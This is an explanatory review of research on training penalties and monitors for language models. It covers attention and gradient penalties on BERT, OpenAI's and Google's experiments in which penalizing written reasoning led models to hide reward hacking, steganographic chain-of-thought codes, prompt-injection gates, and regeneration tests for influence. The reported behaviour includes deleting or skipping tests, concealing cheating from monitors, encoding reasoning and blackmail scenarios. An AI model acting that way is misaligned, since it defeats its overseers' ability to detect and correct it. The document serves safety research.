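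Pruthi and colleagues don't trace BERT's workaround, but a detail that Habacker and colleagues learned from them suggests how it might work. BERT makes its prediction from a special token that can attend to every word in all 12 layers, and the penalty covered only its attention in the last layer. The special token could presumably pick up information about the pronouns in an earlier layer and carry it forward. Pruthi's team had blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, but this wouldn't have stopped the special token from attending to the pronouns.

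They also tested models that write a sequence of words, which is closer to what an assistant does. The models had to copy a sequence, reverse it, swap neighboring pairs, or translate from English to German. For each output word, the forbidden word was the input word it came from. In the reversal task, the penalty cut attention to the correct input word from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 99.8%, compared with 84.1% for a model without attention. Translation quality fell from 24.4 to 20.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but was still well above the 14.9 of a model without attention.

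In these sequence tasks, models that differed only in their random starting values learned different workarounds. Some attended one or two positions away from the correct word, and others put all their attention on the first position. A developer who blocks a workaround in one training run therefore can't assume the next run will use the same one.

### When the penalty did reduce use

On sentiment, the two smaller models lost accuracy. The embedding model fell to chance, so it had apparently stopped getting useful information from the review. The recurrent model fell to 61.0%, above its baseline of 49.1%, so it still used some of that information. The recurrent model may also have stopped using the ranks in the reference letters, since its accuracy dropped to about the level of the model that had no access to them.

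Pruthi and colleagues guess that the smaller models had too few parameters to combine a low penalty with high accuracy. Habacker and colleagues tested this by making the embeddings two and four times as large, which didn't help. With the heavier penalty, the embedding model's accuracy stayed between 51% and 52%, and the recurrent model got slightly worse.

They suggest instead that the models had no useful permitted words to rely on. In the occupation task, a first name such as "Mark" was still permitted and indicates a person's gender, whereas a random Wikipedia sentence contains no clue about a movie. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalized models beat baseline models that could also use first names. BERT also kept about 90% accuracy on sentiment even when the Wikipedia sentence was the only permitted text.

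The routes available to each model seem to explain more. BERT had 11 layers without a penalty. The recurrent model could easily pass a pronoun's gender to the next word, but in the sentiment task it had to carry a judgment of the whole review into an unrelated sentence. The embedding model would have had to enlarge the embeddings of thousands of words instead of a handful of pronouns. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by giving BERT a penalty in every layer.

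### Whether people noticed

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the recurrent model's predictions for biographies in which the words with the most attention were highlighted. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the penalized model's, although both models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate.

The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The original model scored 3.00 and the penalized model 2.67. A model trained instead to push its attention as far as possible from the original pattern scored 1.00. It usually put all its attention on a single meaningless word, which looked suspicious. The penalized model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

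Habacker and colleagues skipped this part of the reproduction because three student readers is a tiny sample. Still, the students agreed almost perfectly, and the result makes sense because if a penalty lowers only the forbidden words' scores, the remaining scores can look like those of an honest model.

### A gradient penalty that worked

A similar penalty had worked as its designers intended a few years earlier. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized gradients instead of attention. For each training example, they added

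λ₁ × Σ_d A_d × (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

where x_d is an input such as a pixel, A_d is 1 if that input is supposed to be irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_k is the probability the network gives to class k. The penalty is large when a small change to an irrelevant input would change the network's probabilities.

They tested it on handwritten digits with a gray square added in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the square and got 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With the penalty, the network got about 96% on the test images, as well as the same network does on normal digits.

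This is much better evidence than a low gradient score. If the network had kept using the square in a way that the gradient didn't detect, the random shades would have kept its test accuracy low.

Ross and colleagues got a similar result on a table that combined measurements of flowers and tumors. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. A network trained with a penalty on those measurements did equally well with and without them.

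They also made small colored images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. A penalty on the corners made the network switch to the top row, but over a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both rules. With penalties on both, it did no better than guessing. So a penalty can make a model give up a forbidden feature, but a weak one may leave the feature partly in use, and the model needs another feature it can use to do better than guessing.

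The paper also describes a way to look for alternative networks when nobody knows which features are irrelevant. You train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a new network with a penalty on those inputs. Then you repeat the process, adding each new network's largest gradients to the penalty. This produces a series of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second network stopped relying on the gray squares, but by the last round some networks were using them again. Perhaps the accumulated penalties covered so much of the digit by then that the networks went back to the squares.

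### Gradient penalties on a language model

Both experiments are old and used models that are tiny by current standards. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) applied the gradient penalty to BERT in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive movie review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test set, they inserted one of the two words at random.

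BERT trained without a penalty relied completely on the planted words, with an accuracy of 50% on average and 0.1% on its worst group of test reviews. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 64.7%, and a version by Ghitu and colleagues raised it to 83.0%. The standard deviations between runs were large, at about 20 and 12 percentage points respectively.

Because the gradient at a single point can mislead, their version searches a list of suspect words for the replacement that makes the gradient largest, and penalizes the gradient there. They prove that if the gradient on the forbidden features stays below δ everywhere within a distance ε, then changing those features by that much can change the output by at most

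δε(1 + ε/2)

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, that is 0.015. The guarantee needs a reliable upper limit on the gradient, which they could compute for small image networks but not for BERT.

The penalties also had drawbacks. On photographs of skin lesions, Ross and colleagues' penalty improved accuracy on the worst-performing group but cut average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%, because the network became less sensitive to the lesions as well. Marking too large an area as irrelevant did more damage than marking too small a one. A developer would therefore do better to forbid a single malicious sentence than the whole email around it. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, penalizing some of them can make a model rely more on the others.

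### Why one penalty worked and the other didn't

An obvious explanation is that Ross and colleagues' network could do well without the forbidden feature. The digit alone was enough to get about 96% right, whereas Pruthi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where accuracy depended on the forbidden words.

But the accuracy lost without the clue doesn't explain very well why the digit network stopped using the gray squares while BERT kept using gender words. The squares raised the digit network's training accuracy by less than two percentage points, from 98% to 99.6%. Gender words raised BERT's accuracy at predicting occupation by about the same amount, from 95.0% to 97.2%.

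The more important difference is probably what each penalty covered. Attention in BERT's last layer is only one of many routes from a pronoun to the prediction. The gradient of the prediction with respect to an input combines the effects of every route through the network, so moving the information to another layer or to a neighboring word doesn't by itself lower the gradient. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the attention penalty left BERT a route that had a very low α and was almost no harder to use, so even a small gain made it worthwhile.

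A model's size matters mainly because larger models usually have more routes through which a forbidden word can influence the output. A modern language model has far more layers than BERT, so a penalty on a few of its attention heads would probably be easier to avoid.

### Recent work on larger models

Researchers still use attention as a training target. *CAT* (2025) adds a loss that pushes a language model's average attention toward words causally related to the one it is writing. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested attention training on 14 text tasks. The training improved average results on 6 tasks for BERT, 8 for ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia and 6 for GPT-Neo. Most of BERT's gains held up when the researchers resampled their three runs, but none of GPT-Neo's did. The gains would probably be more consistent if attention reliably controlled what a model used.

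In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) gave Llama-2-7B four worked examples before each question, with either correct or shuffled labels, and trained it to increase the difference in its attention between the two. Training raised this difference from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its maximum of √2, but the model was no better at using correct examples. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its attention became very concentrated but moved away from the labels. The share of cases in which the most attended word was a label fell from 58% to 26%.

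This is a clear case of a model meeting an attention target in a useless way, but it doesn't show that the training destroyed an ability. Three models that He and Hu trained without the target also gained almost nothing from correct examples on the same questions. On an easier test, the model trained with the target gained the most of the four.

An experiment on already trained models suggests why attention is hard to use as a control. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports that sharpening models' attention barely helped them on a memory test with letters. Removing information about the distracting letters, whichever attention head it came from, cut false alarms from 20–30% to about 10%. Sharpening one head removes only the distracting information that head supplies.

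*SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly edits the weights of neurons and attention heads involved in relying on irrelevant details, instead of training the model with a penalty. It finds them by comparing the model's internal activity on original and altered versions of problems. Because there is no training, no update can reinforce a workaround, but the edit could still miss a route that already exists.

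### What changes when a model writes token by token

None of these experiments penalizes a large language model for attending to a forbidden span and then lets it write notes. The classifier results don't carry over directly to that case, because a classifier can move information to another layer or another word's position but can't write notes.

Deleting a word from a classifier's input and rerunning the model therefore measures the word's total influence. If Pruthi and colleagues had deleted the pronouns from the biographies and rerun the penalized model, many predictions would probably have changed.

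An assistant's notes are randomly sampled, and an ordinary gradient doesn't pass through the sampling. It therefore holds the notes fixed, as a leave-one-out score does, so gradient penalties lose the advantage they had over attention penalties in classifiers.

Attention to a span also rises and falls as a model writes. In a counting task in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), the model attends to the relevant sentence while quoting it, but much less when it reports the count, even though the count still depends on that sentence. An assistant with an answer key might write "the file gives 19" and then, several steps later, give 19 as its answer. A penalty on attention from the final answer to the key would be low even without training to reduce it.

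Extending the penalty to every token the assistant writes would also punish legitimate uses of the email, and it might not work. Pruthi and colleagues applied a penalty to every output word in their sequence models, and the models still got the information from neighboring positions.

*Heads of Security* uses gates to restrict attention rather than penalizing it. The gates multiply each head's attention to untrusted text by a number between 0 and 1 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. They add 46,080 parameters to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training rewards the model for following the user's instruction over an injected one. To test the gates, another language model was trained to write injections. Its strongest attacks succeeded 99% of the time against the original Llama model and 1% of the time with the gates. For a 20-billion-parameter model, the gates reduced the success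 rate from 97% to 10%.

However, the gates usually treat the model's own writing as trusted. If an assistant copied an instruction from an email into its notes, its attention heads could read the copy without the restrictions on the email. The low attack rates suggest this rarely happened in the tests, but the training gave the models no reward for copying instructions into notes.

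## Training against monitors of written reasoning

A classifier under a penalty can change only how it computes its answer, but a language model that reasons in writing can also change what it writes. Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train such models against monitors that read the reasoning and reduce the reward for objectionable content. These experiments resemble training with an attribution penalty in that the model writes its own notes, the monitor's verdict enters training only as a number, and a forbidden shortcut often gets more reward than doing the task as intended.

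But these monitors judge the content of the text rather than what influenced the output, so their penalty pushes a model in nearly the opposite direction from an attribution monitor's. Take the assistant that finds an answer key in its working folder. A monitor that reads the notes penalizes "the file gives 19," so the assistant does better by leaving that line out and copying the answer silently. A leave-one-out monitor that holds the notes fixed penalizes silent copying, so the assistant does better by writing the line down. The experiments can therefore show how readily reinforcement learning finds ways to keep a rewarded action while the monitor's score falls, but not whether a model would move a span's influence into its notes.

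### OpenAI's coding experiment

The best-known experiment is by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which OpenAI released in March 2025. While training its most advanced model at the time, OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating on coding tasks. Two hacks had spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the software skip tests. GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the newer model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the newer model's reasoning, which often described exactly what the model planned to do.

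Because the agent's reasoning so often revealed its cheating, the researchers tested whether penalizing the incriminating thoughts would also stop the cheating, using a less advanced model. The agent received a small codebase in which some unit tests (automatic checks of the code) were failing, and it earned reward if it made all of them pass. To make cheating easy to commit and measure, the researchers let the agent edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the originals. This measure misses some other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code.

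Without a penalty, the agent soon learned to edit the tests. By halfway through training, the monitor, GPT-4o, flagged almost all of the cheating from the reasoning alone. A second agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It cheated less than the first agent and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

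The penalized agent had many more undetected cheats than the unpenalized one, so training had created undetected cheating as well as removing the detected kind. The fall in the detection rate alone would not have shown this, because a similar fall could be harmless. If the penalty had only removed the cheats that the agent planned openly, the few that the monitor had always missed would remain, and the detection rate would drop to zero.

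OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the experiment, gives an example from each agent. The unpenalized agent writes that it can skip all the tests by defining a function that always skips, then defines one. The penalized agent discusses at length why a counter in the program might be going up too often. It ends by proposing a fix "or test adapted to behavior," then deletes the check from the test. That phrase is the closest it comes to an admission, and a stricter monitor might have flagged it.

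Such a crude hack could go undetected because the monitor read only the agent's reasoning. Any monitor that read the code would have seen the deleted check. Baker and colleagues restricted the monitor to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. They think more complex hacks would be harder to carry out without discussing them, but they expect this obstacle to shrink as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

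An attribution monitor that holds the notes fixed has a comparable gap, since it also leaves part of the run out of its score. But the coding agent only had to write less about its plan, whereas an assistant laundering an answer key has to write notes good enough to replace the key. The OpenAI result also only partly resembles laundering, because the unwanted behavior did become less common. The developer would get somewhat better behavior but lose nearly all ability to see what was still going wrong.

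### When the damage began

Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with rejection sampling, which uses the monitor without changing training. The agent produced solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32.

Early in training, the penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalized agent with the filter, and it cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized agent's rate of accepted cheats started to climb quickly, while the filtered agent's rate stayed low. But by the middle of training, the unpenalized agent cheated so often and so openly that filtering left many tasks with no acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

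A developer who stopped training before the climb would therefore have gained from the penalty, but knowing when to stop would have been hard. The researchers could see the climb only because they could restore the original tests and check. The monitor's readings would have looked excellent throughout, so a developer would have had no reason to intervene.

OpenAI ran its experiment on its own models and systems, but *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduces the effect on open models in two environments. One uses basic programming problems that a model can solve honestly. The other, called Largest Island, gives reward only for hacking. The models learned to hide their hacking behind harmless-looking reasoning in both environments, including the one where they could have earned reward honestly.

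The same paper reports that linear probes on the models' internal activity during the reasoning still caught most of the hacking after the text monitor had stopped working. This is encouraging, but the training had not rewarded the models for fooling the probes. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, a probe became much less accurate once training could adjust the model through it.

### Google's accidental penalty

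*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small, and no production model came out of it.

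During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The number of silent hacks probably rose, although the increase in their share doesn't prove it. If the number had stayed the same, openly discussed hacks would have had to fall by 78% for the silent share to rise from 11.2% to 36.4%. The total number of hacks would then have fallen by 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in signs of hacking.

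Suppose instead that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Openly discussed hacks | 89 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these numbers, silent hacking quadrupled and openly discussed hacking barely fell. The 61% drop in terminology would then come mostly from the model using such words less, not from fewer openly discussed hacks. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

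Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the model's thoughts, and in that run hacking-related terms stayed about as frequent as before. So the penalty probably caused the change in wording. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% increase, since hacking often becomes more common during training anyway.

The effect was much milder than in OpenAI's experiment. The model still openly discussed nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, whereas OpenAI's monitor ended up catching almost nothing. But Google, unlike OpenAI, put pressure on the reasoning by accident. An attribution score could likewise enter the reward by a route that the developer has overlooked.

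### Replacing the penalized words

A developer worried about laundering might combine two monitors. A leave-one-out monitor would penalize the assistant for using the answer key directly, and a text monitor would penalize notes that repeat the key's content. The assistant could then keep using the key only by writing notes that contain the answer without appearing to.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested whether models can learn to write such notes. They gave models tasks that are hard to do without written reasoning, and penalized the words that the reasoning would normally need. The reward has the same form as the attribution penalty:

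r = r_task − p

In two of the three tasks, the penalty was p = 1 − e^(−kn), where n is a weighted count of forbidden strings and k sets how quickly the penalty grows. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Removing a forbidden string raises the reward more when fewer remain. With k = 0.075, the value in the coin task below, lowering n from 20 to 19 raises the reward by 0.017, while lowering n from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.072. A further penalty for very short responses kept the model from skipping its reasoning.

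In the arithmetic task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers, and the monitor searched the model's reasoning for a list of ways to write "multiply." Each time the model used a new substitute, the researchers extended the list.

| Forbidden strings | What the model used instead |
|---|---|
| The asterisk | "times" |
| The asterisk, "x," "times," "by" and a few others | A typesetting command for the multiplication dot |
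| About 70 symbols and synonyms | A rare character that looks like an asterisk |

A person reading the reasoning would still follow it easily, which shows how little a model has to change to get past a monitor that matches strings.

In the coin task, the model has to say which side of a coin is facing up after a series of flips. It is told the starting side, and then only whether each flip landed on the same side as before or a different one. The monitor penalized "heads" and "tails," then shorter forms, and finally the letters H and T. In a successful run, the model wrote R for heads and L for tails. In others it used S and D, or P and D. These letters have no obvious connection to the sides of a coin, so a reader would have to work out the code.

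Skaf and colleagues then checked whether the model actually used the letters. They started its reasoning for it, and measured its accuracy on 320 problems:

| How the reasoning began | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model wrote all of it | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

A fixed letter should be right about half the time by chance, so a model that always followed it would be about 50% accurate. The observed accuracy of 55% to 56% suggests that the model relied heavily on the planted letter, and that its final answer followed the letter in roughly seven out of eight cases where the letter was wrong.

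Skaf and colleagues distinguish encoded reasoning from two other kinds that can also escape a monitor. In vacuous reasoning, the text doesn't help the model perform the behavior. In internalized reasoning, the model does useful computation while it writes, but the particular words don't matter. OpenAI's agent may not have needed to encode its reasoning, because deleting a test takes little thought.

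The distinction matters for attribution monitors because a leave-one-out score still detects content that an assistant carries only in its internal activity, but not content it has written down. Encoded notes could therefore get past both of the developer's monitors at once.

### How hard the codes were to find

The coin experiment also provides some of the best evidence that a model may fail to find an indirect route. Only one of the three final runs learned to maximize the reward within its six hours of training, even though the researchers had tuned the settings extensively and tried to make the model explore. They had also introduced the penalties in stages, so that the model could learn the task before it had to avoid any words.

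Two further tests suggest that the obstacle was exploration, meaning that the model could use a code but had trouble finding one. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt told it to use a particular code, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. It also learned faster when the researchers added ready-made successful solutions to the training batches, and adding more sped it up further. Skaf and colleagues call these results weak but promising evidence that current models and training methods rarely discover strict codes unprompted.

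This evidence comes from only three runs of a small, 3-billion-parameter model, which found a code in one of them. Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a benchmark of this ability than any other current model, and that even weaker Gemini models beat OpenAI's. A model with that much control might find such a code much more easily.

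The contrast with the arithmetic task is probably more informative than the one-in-three figure. In the arithmetic task, the model moved from one word to a near-synonym, and each stage of training took one to two hours. The difficulty seems to depend on how far the new text is from what the model would write anyway, so laundering through plain-language notes should take less exploration than either task. Adding a text monitor would make that route harder to find, which may be the strongest practical argument for combining text and attribution monitors.

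### Whether the habit spreads

Skaf and colleagues' third task tested whether a model would apply its substitutions to words it had never been penalized for using. A 7-billion-parameter model read short stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed. Training penalized it for writing certain characters' names in its reasoning. Every 96 training steps, the researchers tested it on stories with new names.

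The model also wrote fewer of the new names, and almost immediately began replacing them with initials, nicknames, lower-case versions or general nouns. It sometimes called characters "Raz," for no apparent reason. Its accuracy dropped when it had almost stopped using names, then recovered as the replacements became common, which suggests it needed some way to refer to the characters.

This is weaker evidence than the coin result. The researchers judged by hand whether each piece of reasoning contained an encoded name, and they didn't repeat the test of planting a substitute to see whether the answer changed. Some of the printed examples are barely coherent. In one, the model's reasoning leaves it unclear whether "Mixology" is a person or a brand. Writing a name in lower case is hardly a code, and in early runs the model seems to have picked up the habit from an instruction to give its answers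 in lower case. Still, the evidence seems to support the basic finding that the model learned something like "avoid names" rather than a list of particular names.

Skaf and colleagues left open whether a model that learns to hide one kind of cheating would hide others. Small Qwen3 models have since done so on multiple-choice questions with leaked information. After training penalized them for discussing some kinds of cheating, they also stopped mentioning a kind they had not been trained on. These models could cheat without any reasoning, so they had less to conceal than the coin model.

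If laundering spread in the same way, a penalty on the influence of emails might teach an assistant a general habit of copying material into its notes and working from the notes. It could then do this with web pages and files, even if the developer had never penalized their influence. A leave-one-out monitor would become less useful even for sources that were not part of the training.

### Penalties that prevented cheating

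Other experiments had much better results. *Steering RL Training* describes what seem to be earlier runs of the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, in which a small Qwen model could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this in only 0.09% of its solutions. When trained without any intervention, it learned to do it within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and by the end it was hacking on 79% of the test problems.

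Penalizing solutions flagged by a perfect monitor kept hacking at about 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained where hacking was impossible. The researchers found this surprising and have no confirmed explanation. Discarding the flagged solutions instead of penalizing them left hacking at 0.9%. The model could still learn to redefine the test function in otherwise correct solutions, a behavior that correlated with the real hack.

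A penalty based on a probe also led to 0% hacking, although the probe classified only about 80% of solutions correctly during training. No run with this penalty produced more than three hacks, out of more than 50,000 solutions, so the model was never regularly rewarded for hacking. Hacking averaged 15% with an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate, made by flipping correct labels. This doesn't show that the less accurate monitor was better, because each setting had only three runs and a single run that discovered the trick accounts for the 15% average.

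These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning mode and it wrote no chain of thought. The monitors judged its code or its internal activity, so it couldn't have evaded them by describing its plans differently. The perfect monitor ran the real tests, so the model would have had to stop hacking to get past it.

An attribution penalty could resemble either experiment. If it scores only direct influence, the model can still use its notes, just as the model in OpenAI's experiment could still cheat in its code. A penalty on total influence would be more like the one based on the real tests. The probe results also suggest that a monitor may not need to be perfect if it stops a shortcut from increasing reward before the model has learned to use it regularly. Such a monitor would help with an assistant that rarely uses its notes to pass on forbidden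 material, but not with one that already does so all the time.

### Predicting when a penalty will do damage

Skaf and colleagues expect hidden reasoning when training rewards a task, a forbidden action increases that reward, and training also penalizes the model's written reasoning about it. The highest reward then goes to a model that still takes the action but writes about it differently, or not at all. If training rewards only the task, the model takes the action and describes it openly. If training penalizes only the reasoning, the model can satisfy the penalty by writing something empty, and gets no better at the forbidden action.

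This predicts that the same penalty can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Suppose a developer penalizes swearing in a model's reasoning. Swearing doesn't help the model solve math problems, so it can just stop. If the developer penalizes any mention of a leaked answer, while the grader continues to reward correct answers, the two parts of the reward conflict. (Skaf and colleagues worry that even a penalty on swearing might teach a model to hide other things, but they have no experiment on this.)

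The model's response also depends on how much it needs the penalized text. If it can't do without the text and can't find a substitute, it has to give up the action or accept the penalty. In the stories task, the model's use of names settled at an intermediate level, apparently because avoiding the remaining names would have hurt its task performance too much.

An attribution penalty on the answer key meets both conditions for damage, because using the key increases the model's reward and the notes can replace the key. A penalty on a malicious email usually doesn't meet the first condition, because using the email doesn't increase reward.

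How the developer combines the rewards can also matter. In preliminary runs of the stories task, Skaf and colleagues added a score for avoiding names to the task score, and the model wrote random text without names instead of trying to answer. They switched to a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, so the model couldn't make up for a useless answer by avoiding names. Subtracting an attribution penalty from the task reward could fail in the same way, because an assistant that writes nonsense isn't influenced by the forbidden span.

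### Rewarding informative reasoning

Instead of penalizing bad reasoning, a developer could reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model will do. Baker and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful, with respect to some property of the output, if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. They suggest looking for training objectives that would encourage this. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

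I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

The mutual information between the reasoning T and the output Y is H(Y) − H(Y|T), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning and H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose an agent cheats on half its tasks. The mutual information is 1 bit if its reasoning always reveals whether it is cheating, and zero if it writes the same bland text every time. A bonus for mutual information would therefore reduce the incentive to write bland text.

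The coin task shows a weakness in this. If R always leads to "heads" and L to "tails," the reasoning contains a full bit of information about the answer, but a monitor without the code can't infer the answer from it. Baker and colleagues make the same point about an agent whose French reasoning is faithful but not legible to a monitor that understands only English.

A developer can fix this by rewarding only the information that a particular monitor manages to extract. If the monitor reads the reasoning and assigns probability q(Y|T) to the output, then

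I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(Y|T)]

where E is the average over the model's runs. A monitor that can't read the code gives each side a probability of 0.5, so the right-hand side is 1 + log₂ 0.5 = 0. A monitor that reads the reasoning correctly and is certain of the answer gets 1 + log₂ 1 = 1. Maximizing the right-hand side favors reasoning that this monitor can understand. The developer then depends on the monitor's ability to judge outputs from text, and a model could still learn to influence its predictions in unintended ways.

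A bonus of this kind could even strengthen the indirect route used in laundering. If an assistant writes "the answer is 19" in its notes and then answers 19, its output is perfectly predictable from its notes, so it would earn the full bonus. A leave-one-out monitor would find no direct influence from the answer key. The laundering would at least happen in readable text, where a person or a text monitor could compare the notes with the key. The bonus therefore addresses hidden reasoning, but a developer would still need another way to measure where the content of the notes came from.

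### The dispute over training on monitors

Baker and colleagues argue that their penalty was a form of step-by-step supervision, and that it made the model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Before these experiments, many researchers thought it was safer to supervise a model's reasoning than only its results, because a model judged only by results can reach a right answer for a bad reason. Supervising each step was meant to prevent this by requiring the model to reason in ways that people approve of. Baker and colleagues note that the research group Ought called this approach "safety by construction."

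OpenAI recommends that developers avoid applying strong pressure to the reasoning of frontier models and be extremely cautious even with light pressure. Dragan and Popa use the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Part of the argument is that if a model learns to hide its intentions, the developer has to go back to monitoring actions and outputs alone, which caught far fewer hacks.

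Leaving the reasoning alone also has drawbacks, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. A developer who puts no pressure on the reasoning gives up the early improvement that the penalty brought. Raw reasoning may also contain things a company doesn't want users to see, such as details of a dangerous chemical that the model considers before refusing to help. OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a summary for users. Long reasoning is also expensive, so companies have a reason to shorten it, which could leave monitors less to read.

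The successful penalties in *Steering RL Training* suggest that penalizing an action a monitor can check is much safer than penalizing a description of the action, so they don't support a blanket rule for or against training on monitors. An attribution score fits neither category neatly. It measures something about how the model produced an action, which is closer to the action than a description is, but the usual ways of computing it take the model's own notes as given.

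Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure to evade it. OpenAI's team used its monitor to find flaws in training tasks and repaired them. This stops the model from earning reward through hacks that the monitor catches, but not through those it misses, so the missed ones could gradually become more common. Baker and colleagues described this pressure as very slight and had seen no sign of any effect. A developer who removed leaked answer keys from training tasks whenever an attribution monitor raised a flag would create the same kind of selection, because the remaining keys would be those whose influence the monitor had failed to detect.

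## Measuring total influence and training for invariance

A leave-one-out score misses indirect influence because software removes the email but keeps the notes the assistant wrote after reading it. A regeneration test removes both. Software deletes or alters the span, the model regenerates everything after it, and the developer compares how often a particular output occurs with and without the change. The difference estimates the span's total influence.

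In the one-bit example, where the assistant acts only on its note, the leave-one-out score was zero, but a regeneration test would find a difference of 72 percentage points. Regeneration removes the email's content from the notes whether it was copied, paraphrased or put in a private code, because the model that writes the new notes is never given the email.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much influence a chain of thought can carry without mentioning the source of that influence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning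 the hint, moved its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint, and let the model continue from there 100 times.

As they moved more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually rose gradually. This setup is the hybrid from Pearl's definitions, in which the hint is gone but the notes come from a model that had read it. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint, so the hint may have worked partly by preventing second thoughts, which no search of the notes would find.

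Editing the notes by hand is a poor substitute for regenerating them. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect. Sentences that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Models also tended to restate ideas that the researchers had removed. If a developer deletes a suspicious note but leaves the email in place, the assistant may write the note again.

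### What a regeneration test costs

A leave-one-out score takes one forward pass over existing text. A regeneration test has to produce new text token by token. If the model is an agent, it also has to call its tools again, in a sandbox so that a test payment doesn't move real money.

Since a model's output varies from run to run, one run of each kind says little. With n runs of each kind, the standard error of the estimated influence is

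√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

where p and q are the chances of the output with and without the span. In the one-bit example, 100 runs of each kind would give 72 points with a standard error of about 5. Small effects need far more. To tell a 52% chance from a 50% chance by the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 9,800 runs of each kind.

Spreading the runs over many tasks makes this practical, but the result is then an average, from which you can infer little about any one task. Suppose a model picks a certain option half the time, whatever the prompt contains. If you run it once with a cue and once without, it will appear to switch toward the option on 25% of questions by chance. You can subtract the switches in the other direction, which are equally common. But this also cancels real influence if a cue pushes the model one way on some questions and the opposite way on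 others.

A regeneration test is therefore better suited to auditing a trained model than to checking every action. It also covers only what the model writes after the test's starting point. If the assistant saved an attacker's address in a memory file last week, deleting today's copy of the email leaves the address in the file. The developer would have to start the test from the moment the email first arrived, or clear the file too.

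### When two spans each suffice

A regeneration test shares one weakness with leave-one-out, which is that it can miss repeated content. Take the earlier case of two emails that both contain the payroll instruction, now with numbers:

| Emails in the context | Chance that the assistant forwards the file |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| Only the second | 90% |
| Only the fourth | 90% |
| Neither | 2% |

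Rewriting the notes after deleting one email doesn't help, because the assistant finds the same instruction in the other. Deleting both emails lowers the chance by 88 percentage points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. When every agent has an identical clone, removing one agent changes nothing, so leave-one-out assigns no credit to any agent.

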